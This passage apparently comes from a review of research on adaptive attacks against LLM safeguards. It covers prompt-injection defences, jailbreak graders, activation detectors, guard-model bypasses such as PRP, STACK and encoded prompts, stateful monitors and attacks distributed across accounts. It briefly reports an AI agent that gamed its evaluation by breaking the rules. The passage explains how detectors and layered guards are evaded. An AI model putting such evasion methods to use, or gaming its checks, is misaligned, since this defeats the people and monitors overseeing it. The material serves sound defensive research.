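The attack success rate against Spotlighting did rise from 1% to above 95%, but the comparison is somewhat misleading because the 1% was measured on MetaSecAlign, a model already trained against prompt injection. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the success rate of static attacks only from 30% to 28%, so it gave little protection even before attackers adapted to it. PIGuard and MELON are better examples of defences that stopped static attacks but failed against adaptive ones, since the success rate against both rose from 0% to over 70% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

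The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a static test could not have detected any benefit from adding one. The search attack succeeded in 75% of cases against the undefended model and in 47% with Spotlighting. This drop seems to conflict with Nasr and colleagues' conclusion that prompting defences add no robustness. They ran the search only once per case and report that results vary a lot between runs, so chance may explain some of the drop. They expect a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini but did not test this.

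PIGuard was relatively successful at stopping attacks, but an agent that used it completed only 39% of ordinary tasks, about half as many as an undefended agent. Protect AI's detector reduced the agent's usefulness just as much and stopped far fewer attacks. Tuning either detector to block harmless material less often would probably raise the attack success rate.

Nasr and colleagues kept each defence's original test where they could, so the tasks, models and attackers differ, and these percentages cannot be used to rank all 12 defences. For example, Circuit Breakers failed in 100% of cases and PIGuard in 71%, but Circuit Breakers was tested on harmful requests to a chatbot and PIGuard on planted instructions to an agent, so the lower figure does not mean PIGuard is the better defence.

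### How much effort the attacks took

Successful attacks in the agent tests usually took few queries, which weakens the objection that a company will rarely face an attacker with as much computing power as Nasr and colleagues assume. They capped the search at 800 queries per case, and it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. When the search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries to the first success was between 13 and 46, depending on the defence. Against GPT-5 Mini, it was between 38 and 110. These medians leave out failed searches, so they understate the typical effort, but almost anyone could send a few dozen queries.

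The objection is stronger when applied to what the attacker could see. The search received each detector's confidence score as well as its verdict, and a company can easily hide the score. The attacker also never lost an account for sending repeated attacks. Adapting the reinforcement-learning attacker required training a language model, and Nasr and colleagues don't report what that cost.

Human attackers needed less information. The contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions but did not know whether a defence was present, so they adapted to the agent's behaviour rather than the defence's design. They still beat every challenge. On 29 cases that the contestants and the search both attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the contestants, taken together, in 100%. This comparison favours the humans, because a case counted as broken if any one of up to several hundred people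 broke it, while the search had a single run. Only three people attempted all 29 cases. Compared with the search, the best did slightly better, succeeding in 75%, and the other two did worse.

In one of the contest's tasks, 11.1% of submissions worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defence, and 0.4% worked when MELON protected it. If submissions were independent, an attacker would need about 26 for a 95% chance of success without MELON and about 750 with it. MELON did not stop every attack, but it seems to have made success take much more work. Spotlighting showed no such benefit. On four of six models, submissions succeeded more often with it than without it, perhaps because different people attempted the defended and undefended versions or put different amounts of effort into them.

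Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needed its own analysis. The search attack partly overturns this, as one general procedure broke most of the agent defences. It could do so because a language model did some of the analysis, reading the system's responses and suggesting what to try next. Nasr and colleagues still regard automated attacks as less reliable than skilled people and recommend that defenders use both.

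### Which defences the researchers chose

A retest of 12 defences can show that each of them is weak, but not what share of all defences would fail, because the 12 were not a random sample. Many of them are academic prototypes. The list includes products such as Model Armor, but no complete safeguard pipeline from a leading AI developer.

Nasr and colleagues also left out a type of defence that would have done well. In "plan-then-execute" systems such as CaMeL, the agent chooses its actions before it reads any untrusted material. An instruction hidden in an email then cannot add an action to the plan, however persuasive it is, so the attack would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen cases. Amer and colleagues similarly suggest controlling actions instead of text. Nasr and colleagues point out that plan-then-execute systems suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful.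 For example, an agent told to read an email and follow its instructions cannot plan its actions in advance. The omission is reasonable in a study of whether defences withstand clever wording, but the results do not cover every known defence against prompt injection.

There is no obvious equivalent for jailbreaks. The user writes the whole request and the harm usually lies in the answer, so a developer cannot separate trusted instructions from untrusted material in the same way.

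### When the grader is wrong

In the AgentDojo benchmark, researchers can check fairly objectively whether a prompt injection succeeded, because a program records whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as sending an email or deleting a file. But jailbreak results usually depend on an automatic grader's judgement.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how much the choice of grader matters. They ran eight existing attacks on three open models with 50 harmful requests, and graded the answers in three ways. The simplest grader searched for refusal phrases and counted an answer as a success if it found none. The second was a classifier that other researchers had trained on human preferences between answers. The third was a language model that followed a published scoring scheme called StrongREJECT:

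z = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8.

Here r is 1 if the answer is a refusal and 0 otherwise, while s and c rate how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5. An answer counted as a success if z was above 0.5. One that scored 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness would have a z of 5/8, or 0.625, and count as a success.

One attack translates the request into a language such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, for which models have had less safety training. Of the eight attacks, it had the highest success rate by the keyword test, at 144 of 150 cases (96.0%), and the lowest by the StrongREJECT test, at 4 of 150 (2.7%). Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final answers that the classifier's selection procedure had chosen from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which neither refused the request nor helped with it.

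Neither grader is always stricter. An attack that wraps requests in layers of fiction had a success rate of 0% according to the classifier and 37.3% according to the StrongREJECT grader. Nguyen and colleagues did not have people label every answer, so they cannot say which grader was more accurate in each case.

Grading errors matter more when each request is tried many times. When Nguyen and colleagues put each unaltered request to Llama 2 one hundred times, every request succeeded at least once by the keyword test, and half did by the StrongREJECT test. Some of these successes are probably genuine, since a model that refuses once may comply on a later try. But if a grader wrongly counted 1% of harmless answers as successes, independently of one another, it would report at least one false success for 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, of requests that received 100 harmless answers.

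Grader error also affects the earlier retests. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that about 20% of the successes their judge, GPT-4, reported on one Claude model were false, though the figure was below 5% on others. The two jailbreak results from Nasr and colleagues are more exposed to grader error than their agent results, because the attacker's score against RPO and Circuit Breakers included the verdict of an automatic safety classifier. An attacker trained on such a score can learn to satisfy the classifier without getting harmful help. Something similar happened in their tests of StruQ, where the attacker raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, which showed nothing useful about the defence.

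Nasr and colleagues read all the successful attacks themselves, which rules out the crudest errors, such as counting a translated request as a jailbreak. But only a specialist could judge whether technical instructions would work. *Revisiting JBShield* cites separate evidence against Circuit Breakers, an earlier attack by Schwinn and Geisler that succeeded every time on both released models after three changes to the test the defence's developers had used. That attack altered the numbers that represent words inside the model, which requires white-box access, whereas Nasr and colleagues used ordinary text.

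### Detectors that read a model's internals

If an attacker can always reword a request, a defender might do better to check something other than its wording. Several detectors monitor a model's activations, also called hidden states, assuming that jailbreaks leave a recognisable trace there. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026) retested three of these detectors and a fourth, GradSafe, which examines gradients.

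HiddenDetect compares hidden states with a direction associated with refusing. HSF applies a small classifier to the last layer. SaP defines a safe region by a set of boundaries and flags any input whose hidden state falls outside it. Zhang and colleagues set each detector's alarm threshold to block about 5% of ordinary harmless prompts, then searched for prompts that would minimise a combined loss:

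L = (1 − λ) × L_jailbreak + λ × L_evasion.

The first term is low when the model is likely to comply, and the second is low when the detector registers nothing unusual. The weight λ sets the balance between them. This is the approach that Carlini and Wagner had used on images, with a different evasion term for each detector. Against HiddenDetect, for example, the attack reduced the similarity between the hidden states and the refusal direction.

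| Detector | Llama 2: attacks caught | Llama 2: undetected jailbreaks | Vicuna: attacks caught | Vicuna: undetected jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 4% | 78% | 0% | 90% |
| SaP | 0% | 62% | 0% | 92% |
| HSF | 28% | 48% | 0% | 90% |
| GradSafe | 12% | 50% | 0% | 81% |
| Manifold Trajectory Kinetics | 76% | 17% | 85% | 13% |

In a separate test on GCG jailbreaks, the first four detectors had caught between 38% and 83% of them. The columns for undetected jailbreaks show the attack success rate multiplied by the share of attacks that the detector missed. This product is the true rate of undetected jailbreaks only if an attack's success is independent of whether it evades the detector, and prompts that evade a detector may well be less effective as jailbreaks. For the first four detectors, the Vicuna figures do not depend on that assumption, because those detectors caught essentially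 none of the attacks.

Hidden states contain thousands of numbers, which helps the attacker. A detector such as SaP imposes a limited set of conditions, and an attacker who satisfies them all can still change the hidden states in many other ways. *Revisiting JBShield* cites similar results by Bailey and colleagues, who bypassed leading detectors of this type by searching for harmful prompts with activations that looked benign.

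These attacks show that a jailbreak can succeed without the trace these detectors look for. They require the parameters of both the model and the detector, so an outsider could not run them directly against a company that keeps both private. The models tested are also small and date from 2023, so the same percentages may not hold for larger ones.

The last row of the table shows the detector that Zhang and colleagues propose. At every layer, it ranks a bank of harmless and harmful prompts by their distance from the new prompt and records how high the nearest harmless ones rank. A jailbreak tends to look harmful in some layers and harmless in others, and the detector flags prompts that shift in this way. It did far better than the others, but only its designers have attacked it, so the lesson from Tramèr and colleagues applies.

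Another reason for caution is that a ranking has no gradient, so Zhang and colleagues could not optimise against the detector directly. They used substitute targets instead, such as moving the hidden states closer to those of harmless prompts. Athalye and colleagues found that image defences looked stronger than they were when attackers faced the same problem. When Zhang and colleagues gave one of their three substitutes 30% of the weight or more, the detector caught every attack and almost none succeeded as jailbreaks. An attack that is caught more often as evasion gets more weight is probably optimising the wrong thing. The other two substitutes worked better and still rarely got a successful jailbreak past the detector, so the defence may be a real improvement, but an outside team would have to build its own attack to find out.

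### What an attacker learns from failing

A persistent attacker gets more attempts and also learns from each failure, and none of the retests so far separates these two advantages. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, designed a benchmark that can separate them. It has 21 scenarios, mostly about prompt injection and leaking private data. In one, a model judging academic papers reads an authors' reply containing a forged change to a reviewer's score. An attacking model has up to 15 rounds to make the defending model break its instructions. The attacker remembers previous rounds, but the defender starts afresh each time.

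Jain and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as both attackers and defenders in 945 contests. In the first round, attackers succeeded against these defenders in 0%, 0% and 1% of contests, so all three models would have looked almost perfectly secure in a one-round test. Within 15 rounds, attackers succeeded in 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% of contests, and the success rate was still rising when the contests ended. (Their ICML conference abstract gives a slightly higher range, 8.3% to 19.0%.)

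In a follow-up on three scenarios, Jain and colleagues took away the attacker's memory but still allowed it 15 attempts per contest. The attacker had won 13 of 36 contests with memory. Without it, the attacker won none despite making 540 attempts in all, so retrying alone does not explain the difference. This is the clearest evidence that the simple formula for repeated independent attempts can badly underestimate an adaptive attacker. The experiment is small, however, and its results may not extend beyond the three scenarios that Jain and colleagues chose.

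Attacks that emerged this way were often specific to one target. Jain and colleagues recorded the inputs from 62 successful contests and replayed them without adapting them. The inputs worked again on the original model in 67% of trials but on a different model in only 12%. Transfer also depended on which model the inputs had first beaten. Those that had beaten GPT-5.4 beat Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those that had beaten Gemini beat GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114. A developer who tests a new model against attacks collected from an older or weaker one may therefore be reassured but miss the new model's own weaknesses.

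Averages also hid some of those weaknesses. Opus and GPT-5.4 had similar overall results, but in a larger follow-up on one scenario, attackers got Opus to reveal a password in 30 of 60 contests and GPT-5.4 in 6. Gemini rarely revealed the password, but it accepted the forged review score in 26 of 60 contests, compared with none for Opus and one for GPT-5.4.

A simple written defence partly helped. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the defender to trust the original task over later additions that contradict it. Across six scenarios, the attack success rate fell from 41% to 26%. The forged review went from 13 successes in 45 contests to none, but the password leaked just as often as before. Nasr and colleagues had found that prompting defences were nearly useless on most models. The two studies used different tasks, and 15 rounds is far fewer than 800 queries, so a longer attack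 might have reduced the benefit. The paragraph also addressed one particular trick, and the contests that relied on that trick improved most.

Letting the defender remember earlier rounds also helped. In three scenarios, the attacker's success rate fell from 57% against a defender that started afresh to 31% against one that kept the whole conversation. It fell further, to 15%, when Jain and colleagues also gave the attacker instructions written for a continuing conversation, which suggests that the instructions did not help it. With 54 contests in each condition, the sizes of these effects are uncertain. On a public service, an attacker could erase the defender's memory by opening a new conversation, unless the operator keeps records that link conversations.

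## Laboratory attacks on guard models and multi-stage pipelines

A guard model is usually a neural network, like the model it protects, and blocks any text whose harm score passes a threshold. Training makes these scores fairly reliable on ordinary text but barely constrains them on unusual text, so some strings lower the score of any text they are added to. Attackers can search for these strings, much as they searched for changes to images that fool classifiers. The four detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested look for prompt injections, so guards built to stop jailbreaks need separate tests.

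### When the guard is the target

Many jailbreaks target only the main model, so whether they also get past a guard is largely luck. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) targets both by giving GCG, the method that searches for nonsense strings, the extra goal of lowering the guard's harm score. Meta's guard model Llama Guard 3 had caught every prompt with an ordinary GCG string, but caught only 1 of 50 in the new attack. WildGuard had caught nearly all the ordinary prompts and now caught 11 of 50. Two other Meta guards, which had caught 61% and 92% of the ordinary prompts, caught none of the new ones.

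LADE, the detector the paper proposes, still caught 24 of 50. It reads the main model's probabilities for the first token of its answer, so an attacker who wants to change that reading has to change how the model starts its answer while still getting harmful help from it. That should make LADE harder to fool than a separate guard, but the evidence is a single white-box attack by LADE's own designers.

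Some attacks on guards have little effect. *SelfGrader* (2026) used random search to look for strings that would make a guard allow a prompt. Against Llama Guard, adding these strings made the original jailbreaks only slightly more successful. This may be because the attack was weak, since random search doesn't use gradients, and not because the guard was strong.

A guard's measured performance also depends on which text the researchers give it. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) tested a text-only guard in front of two models that accept images. When the harmful request was inside an image, the guard could not read it, and every refusal came from the models. When the guard read the encoded attack as an attacker would send it, it accounted for 41% to 45% of refusals. When the researchers gave it the plain request behind the attack, it accounted for 99%. Testing with the plain request therefore makes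 the guard appear to stop attacks that it would often miss in use.

### Reaching a guard through the model's answer

An attacker does not write the text that an output guard reads, because the main model does. Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2024) found a way around this in *PRP*, an early attack on output guards. They first looked for a string Δ that makes the guard pass any response beginning with it. They then wrote a passage p that gets the main model to begin its response with Δ. If both parts worked perfectly, any prompt x that already jailbreaks the main model would also get past the guard:

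M(p + x) = Δ + M(x), and G(Δ + M(x)) = pass.

M is the main model, G is the guard's verdict, and the plus sign joins two pieces of text. In practice both parts are imperfect. A longer Δ fooled the guard more often, but the main model copied it less accurately.

To find Δ, Mangaokar and colleagues made small changes to a string and kept those that made the guard more likely to classify a set of harmful responses as harmless. Random changes worked about as well as changes chosen with gradients. On the open model Guanaco, GCG succeeded on 88% of harmful requests with no guard and on 14% when another open model, Vicuna, acted as the guard. With the guard in place, PRP raised the success rate to 91%.

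The attack also worked on guards that the researchers had never queried. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 was the best guard against persuasive rewriting, which rewords requests using techniques such as appeals to authority. GPT-3.5 cut that attack's success rate on Meta's Llama 2 from 66% to 0%. PRP raised the rate to 80% using a string developed on other models. The rate may have exceeded the original 66% because the added passage contains sample questions and answers, which can make a model more likely to comply.

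PRP can only get an existing jailbreak past the guard. GCG never worked on the large Llama 2 model, and adding PRP raised its success rate to 2% at most. The reported success rates may also be too high, because Mangaokar and colleagues used keyword grading, which Nguyen and colleagues found can count useless answers as successes. Mangaokar and colleagues also didn't test PRP against an input guard, which might have blocked its unusual prompts.

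### An open pipeline and the attacks it stopped

In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), mainly from FAR.AI and the UK government's AI Security Institute, built a full safeguard pipeline from open models and attacked it. The pipeline placed a safety-trained model, Qwen3-14B, between an input guard and an output guard. They tried six guard models. Two of these were general-purpose language models, Gemma 2 and a smaller Qwen3, which they turned into guards with written instructions and a few examples.

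They set every pipeline to block 15% of harmless requests. Using the same rate made the comparison fair, and the high rate favoured the defender, since few services could tolerate so many false positives. They counted an answer as a success only if it got full marks on the StrongREJECT scale for being both specific and convincing.

The table shows the share of requests on which each of three existing attacks worked. The requests come from ClearHarm, a set of weapons questions that have no innocent purpose. Persuasive rewriting had 40 tries per request. ReNeLLM, which rewrites the request and places it inside another task, had 200. Best-of-N, which makes random changes to spelling and capitals, had 1,000.

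| Guard model | Persuasive rewriting | ReNeLLM | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% | 62% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 84% | 28% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 77% | 42% | 3% |
| WildGuard | 64% | 100% | 4% |
| ShieldGemma | 13% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3 with instructions | 1% | 9% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 with instructions | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The pipeline with Gemma 2 stopped all three attacks on plainly dangerous requests. It outperformed ShieldGemma, which Google had made by training the same base model specifically as a guard. On a broader set of requests, persuasive rewriting still succeeded 12% of the time, probably because many of those requests could have a legitimate purpose. A developer who tested only these three attacks on plainly dangerous requests would have concluded that the pipeline was secure.

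### Defeating one stage at a time

None of those attacks was designed for a pipeline. McKenzie and colleagues therefore developed STACK, short for "staged attack", which attacks each stage separately and then combines the successful attacks. In the main version, the attacker learns only whether a request was blocked and, if so, at which stage.

The attack begins with persuasive rewriting, which already works on the main model. It then searches for a string that gets the rewritten requests past the input guard. Finally, it searches for a string that gets the answers past the output guard, and has the main model repeat that string in its response, as in PRP. A candidate string for the output guard counts as a failure if it triggers the input guard, so the attacker keeps the progress made in the earlier steps.

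One-bit feedback normally gives a search little information. McKenzie and colleagues got more by testing each candidate string on a batch of requests. If one string gets three requests out of ten past the guard and another gets two, the first is probably better. This works only if some requests get through.

The added string greatly lowered the guards' harm scores. In one example, the input guard scored a rewritten request at 0.9998 without the string and 0.014 with it, against a blocking threshold of 0.047. The output guard's score for the answer fell from 0.996 to 0.002, against a threshold of 0.011. Both guards passed the exchange, even though their thresholds were low enough to block text they rated very unlikely to be harmful.

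STACK's best result from four combinations of strings was a 71% success rate on the ClearHarm requests, compared with 0% for persuasive rewriting alone. The searches took 507 hours on a high-end graphics processor and cost about $1,000, excluding the considerable cost of earlier trial and error. With other main models and a broader set of requests, the success rate was always above 30%.

The pipeline still gave some protection, since persuasive rewriting succeeded on 99% of requests without guards. The attack succeeded less often against the pipeline partly because the added strings sometimes distracted the main model and made its answers less useful.

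McKenzie and colleagues also tried a transfer attack. They developed strings on a substitute pipeline with different guards and used them on the Gemma 2 pipeline, where the strings succeeded on 33% of requests. The attack took about $30 of computing and only 40 queries per request, so an operator would be less likely to notice it. However, to save time, the team chose the strings by testing them on the target's individual components. An attacker without access to those components would have to test combinations on the whole pipeline and might do worse.

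The transferred string for the output guard also had to come at the end of the answer. Many services check an answer while the model is still writing it, and a guard that does this would reach the harmful text before the string. But the user may see the start of a harmful answer before the guard stops it, and could piece together a full answer from several of these fragments.

### The arithmetic of staging

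Suppose a pipeline has two layers, and each lets through 1 candidate in 1,000, independently of the other. An attacker who has to beat both at once needs, on average,

1 / (0.001 × 0.001) = 1,000,000 tries.

Now suppose the attacker can tell which layer blocked each attempt. The attacker can look for something that beats the first layer, keep it, and then look for something to add that beats the second:

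1 / 0.001 + 1 / 0.001 = 2,000 tries.

Staging makes the difficulties of the layers add up instead of multiplying. A third layer of the same strength would raise the figure to a billion without staging, but to only 3,000 with it.

The smaller number depends on two conditions. The attacker must be able to tell when the first layer has been beaten, and the two solutions must work together. If only one in ten solutions to the second layer left the first solution intact, the second search would take 10,000 tries instead of 1,000. The defender can influence both conditions:

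| Defender's choice | Average number of tries |
|---|---|
| Tell the user which layer blocked the request | 2,000 |
| Use one refusal message, but return it sooner when the first layer blocks | About 2,000, or more if the timing is hard to measure |
| Make the message and timing identical for both layers | 1,000,000 |
| Make them identical, but use a publicly available model as the first layer | 1,000 on a private copy, then 1,000 on the service |
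| Make them identical, but use layers that share the same weakness | 1,000 |

To get the larger number, a defender therefore has to hide which layer blocked the request, keep the guards private and choose layers that fail on different inputs. Hiding the feedback does not help if one trick beats both layers. To reduce this risk, McKenzie and colleagues gave their output guard only the model's answer, not the user's request, so a string aimed at the input guard would not reach the output guard directly.

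A real attacker's odds also improve during a search, so the arithmetic illustrates the principle but does not predict how long an attack will take. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, the same team's summary of the research, describes knowing which layer blocked a request as critical to STACK's effectiveness. That is plausible, but the team did not run the same attack with this information hidden. The transfer attack's lower success rate does not confirm the claim, because that attack also used different strings, different training data and much less computing.

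### What a refusal gives away

At the time of McKenzie and colleagues' research, the programming interface for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 disclosed which component had blocked a request. OpenAI's GPT-5 did not disclose this directly, but an attacker could infer it from the system's responses to successive requests. The team recommends making all refusals look alike, for example by having the main model write the refusal even when a guard made the decision. They also recommend running the remaining stages even after an early one has blocked the request, so that response times don't reveal which stage blocked it, although this uses computing power on answers that nobody will receive.

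To make transfer attacks harder, they also advise developers not to release their guards or closely related models, either as open models or as separate moderation services. They recommend training guards on private data, so that an attacker's substitute is less like the real one.

When a refusal gives no explanation, a user whose harmless request was blocked may not know whether to reword it, leave out a detail or give up. *FORK* (2026) proposes a guard that learns from past exchanges which facts in its refusals helped legitimate tasks recover and which were unnecessary or could help an attacker. Researchers also use the information in refusals, and the 0%-to-99% comparison was possible because the guard's refusals had a fixed wording. A company can record in its own logs which layer blocked a request, without telling the user.

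### Guards with less capacity than their models

Ball and colleagues needed a specially constructed model to prove that fast prompt filters can fail. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025) used the same principle in a practical attack, described in *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting*.

Some attacks encode a harmful request so that decoding it takes many simple steps. The main model has time to work through them, but a fast guard does not. The decoded request then appears in the model's own output, which input guards usually do not check.

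Fairoze and colleagues tested 14 open models as guards. DeepSeek-V3 gave the encoded requests an average harm score of about 0.05 out of 1 and answered in about 0.05 seconds. DeepSeek-R1, a version of the same model that reasons before answering, gave them an average score of about 0.95 but took 3.5 seconds on average. The extra time seems to explain much of the difference, although R1's additional training may also have helped. Some smaller guards missed the attack even when allowed to reason.

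The team also tried 12 harmful requests on several companies' chat services in 2025. The attack worked for all 12 on Google Gemini, DeepSeek Chat and xAI's Grok, and for 11 on Mistral's Le Chat. Known jailbreaks without the encoding never worked on Gemini or DeepSeek, so the encoding clearly mattered there. Known jailbreaks already worked for 11 of the 12 requests on Grok and Le Chat (the team counted some partial successes), so those results are little evidence of the encoding's effect.

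ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI resisted the attack. They often began to write harmful text and then removed it, which suggests that an output guard had caught it. Fairoze and colleagues argue that developers cannot fix the weakness by teaching guards to recognise particular encodings, because attackers can always invent others. They add that blocking all encoded text would frustrate programmers and students. These are strong reasons not to rely on an input guard alone, though an attacker would need a further trick to get past an output guard.

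### Attack algorithms written by AI agents

People designed the search methods behind all of these attacks, but in *Claudini* (2026), researchers had AI agents design them. Nasr and colleagues had already used a language model to write attack inputs, whereas the agents in *Claudini* wrote the programs that search for such inputs.

The main agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, received the code and results of 33 earlier methods and a script for testing new ones within a fixed computing budget. It wrote and tested about 100 new methods per run, using earlier results to plan each one. The target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open guard model from OpenAI that reasons about a written safety policy before giving a verdict. The attack searches for a string that makes the guard skip this reasoning and classify a harmful request as safe.

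The agent developed its methods on a single harmful request, and the researchers then tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best earlier method got past the guard on 19 of the 40 (47.5%). The best methods from two separate runs got past it on 30 and 32 (75% and 80%). The researchers picked each run's best method by its score on those same 40 requests, which probably inflates the two higher figures somewhat.

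The agents relied heavily on earlier human work. The researchers measured this on a separate task, forcing an open model to produce a random sequence of tokens, using the loss

L(x) = −Σ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁), summed over the tokens of the target.

Here x is the string the attacker adds, tᵢ is the i-th token of the target, and p is the probability the model gives that token. A loss of zero means the model is certain to produce the target. With all 33 earlier methods, Claude Opus 4.6 reduced the loss to 0.12, but with only GCG and internet access, it reached 2.12. The corresponding losses for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were 1.06 and 6.03.

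Most of the progress came from combining parts of existing methods and adjusting their settings. The few new ideas were mainly ways to get a stalled search moving again. Even so, methods developed on the random-token task also worked for prompt injection, succeeding in every test against the largest version of MetaSecAlign, compared with 82% for the best earlier method.

In one run, the agent started cheating after about 95 attempts, for example by using longer strings than the rules allowed and starting new searches from its previous best answer. Its score on the training request improved, but the problem showed up in the researchers' separate test, where the methods did no better on the other requests.

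The 80% figure measures how often the guard gave the wrong verdict. It differs from a jailbreak rate because the model behind the guard might still refuse or be confused by the added string. The attack needs the guard's parameters, so an outsider could not run it directly on a private guard. But developers have their own guards' parameters and could run a similar search before release. The researchers argue that every new defence should have to survive such a test.

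### From open replicas to proprietary systems

On an open pipeline, researchers can remove a layer, read every score and repeat an attack with one thing changed. They can rarely do this with a company's system, so open replicas are better for learning why an attack works. Replicas are much less useful for predicting how often the attack would succeed against the real system.

The STACK pipeline may be easier to attack than the commercial systems it replicates. According to *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, companies probably use much larger models, and Anthropic generated large amounts of training data for Constitutional Classifiers, which the team did not do for its guards. Companies can also ban accounts that keep triggering a guard. But a company could rarely accept blocking 15% of harmless requests, so its guards may have to be more lenient than the replica's.

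McKenzie and colleagues then attacked Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, again one component at a time. With a single template, they got Opus 4 to answer 79 of 100 harmful questions about biological weapons, and all 100 when they also allowed rewording. They also found a jailbreak for GPT-5. The staged approach therefore also worked on commercial systems, but the particular methods often did not. Persuasive rewriting, which had worked on nearly every request to the undefended open model, was ineffective against Opus 4. The automated search also failed against Opus 4's input guard at first, because the guard blocked every candidate and the search had nothing to improve on. It succeeded only after the team found a partial weakness by hand.

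The searches sent so many harmful requests that Anthropic would have banned the team's account if it had not approved the work in advance. After the team reported its findings, Anthropic and OpenAI fixed some of the weaknesses.

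## Experiments that follow several rounds of attack and repair

Most retests stop once an attack succeeds. They show that a defence was weak, but not whether its developers could have fixed it or how long a fix would have lasted. In a few studies, researchers repaired the defence and attacked it again. The longest series of attacks and repairs involves stateful defences and began with image classifiers.

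### Catching the search

An attacker who can't see inside an image classifier has to find an adversarial example by trial and error, which can take thousands of nearly identical images. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed detecting this search instead of judging each image alone. Their detector keeps each account's recent images. A neural network E turns every image into a list of numbers, so that images that look alike get similar numbers. The detector then measures how close a new image x is to the 50 most similar images from the same account:

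d(x) = (1/50) × Σ ‖E(x) − E(xᵢ)‖, summed over those 50 images.

If d(x) falls below a threshold, the operator closes the account. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that about 0.1% of ordinary images would trigger it.

Two standard attacks still succeeded every time, but one triggered an average of 288 detections and the other 6,377, so an attacker would have needed hundreds or thousands of accounts to produce one adversarial example. Chen and colleagues also attacked their own defence by disguising the images, for example with random rotations or changes in brightness, so that successive queries looked less alike. In their tests of one attack, every disguise still triggered at least 100 detections on average. They concluded that an adaptive attacker could weaken the defence but not defeat it.

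This defence relied on accounts being costly to open. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) assumed that attackers could have as many accounts as they liked. Their detector compares each image with recent images from all users and refuses any that is too similar, without banning anyone. It compares fingerprints made with a one-way hash, a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse, so that attackers cannot calculate which changes to an image would alter its fingerprint. Blacklight detected most attacks within two to six queries and cut their success rate to 0%. Against the 2019 detector, attackers who carried on after being detected had succeeded 78% to 100% of the time.

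Feng, Fawaz and colleagues then broke both detectors and two others in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023). An attacker can learn something from every refusal about how similar queries can be before the detector refuses them. Their method, OARS, uses its early queries to estimate that limit and then searches with images that are just different enough. Six standard attacks had never succeeded against Blacklight, but with OARS the best of them succeeded at least 99% of the time on each of three image collections. Attackers could break the 2019 detector without OARS, because newer search methods used so few queries that two or three accounts were enough.

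Feng and colleagues also tried to repair Blacklight. A stricter similarity threshold raised its false-positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, and all six attacks still succeeded more than 63% of the time. When Blacklight ran together with another detector, the best attack still succeeded 95% of the time. Blacklight also added little to the attacker's costs. One attack took about 900 queries on an undefended classifier and about 1,500 against Blacklight, a difference of less than a dollar at commercial prices. The largest increase was about $18.

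An attacker using OARS does not need to know which of these detectors is in use, or whether there is one at all, because the refusals provide the necessary information. Keeping a detector's settings secret would therefore have given little protection. Feng and colleagues considered hiding the refusals by returning random labels, but expected attackers to recognise the randomness from the pattern of responses.

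Most of this work concerned images, but Feng and colleagues ran a small test on text. Blacklight had cut the success rate of a synonym-swapping attack from 100% to 0%. An early text version of OARS brought it back up to 78%, although the attack had to change about a fifth of the words.

### A monitor for attacks spread over many accounts

Stateful defence is harder for language models because two requests can mean the same thing but share few words, and thousands of honest users may ask nearly the same question. A defence therefore has to compare the meanings of requests, then decide whether a group of similar requests is harmful.

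In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor to catch cyberattacks that are divided among many accounts so that each conversation looks like routine engineering. Such attacks are a version of the mosaic attack that Glukhov and colleagues described. To test the monitor, they first built one. An open model, gpt-oss-120b, split hard security exercises into pieces and gave them to agents running on the stronger GPT-5.2, and no agent saw the whole task. The open model could not solve any of these exercises alone, but it solved 37% to 40% of them this way. A standard monitor that read one conversation at a time caught nearly every attack contained in a single conversation, but only about 20% of the distributed ones.

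The new monitor works in four steps:

1. A standard monitor scores each request for suspiciousness.
2. An embedding model turns the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. The monitor adds the request to the cluster of earlier requests with the most similar numbers, whichever accounts they came from.
4. When a request looks suspicious or its cluster has accumulated enough evidence, a language model reads the most suspicious items together and decides whether they belong to an attack.

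The last step is slow but rare, so about 99% of requests are hardly delayed.

The new monitor did somewhat better than the standard one. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught between 81% and 87% of attacks while refusing something in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations, whereas the standard monitor caught 75% at a false-positive rate of 2.7%. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 66% and the standard one 55%, both at a false-positive rate of 1.5%. Brown and colleagues found that the advantage narrows as the proportion of harmless traffic grows, and a large service would probably have a far higher proportion than these tests did.

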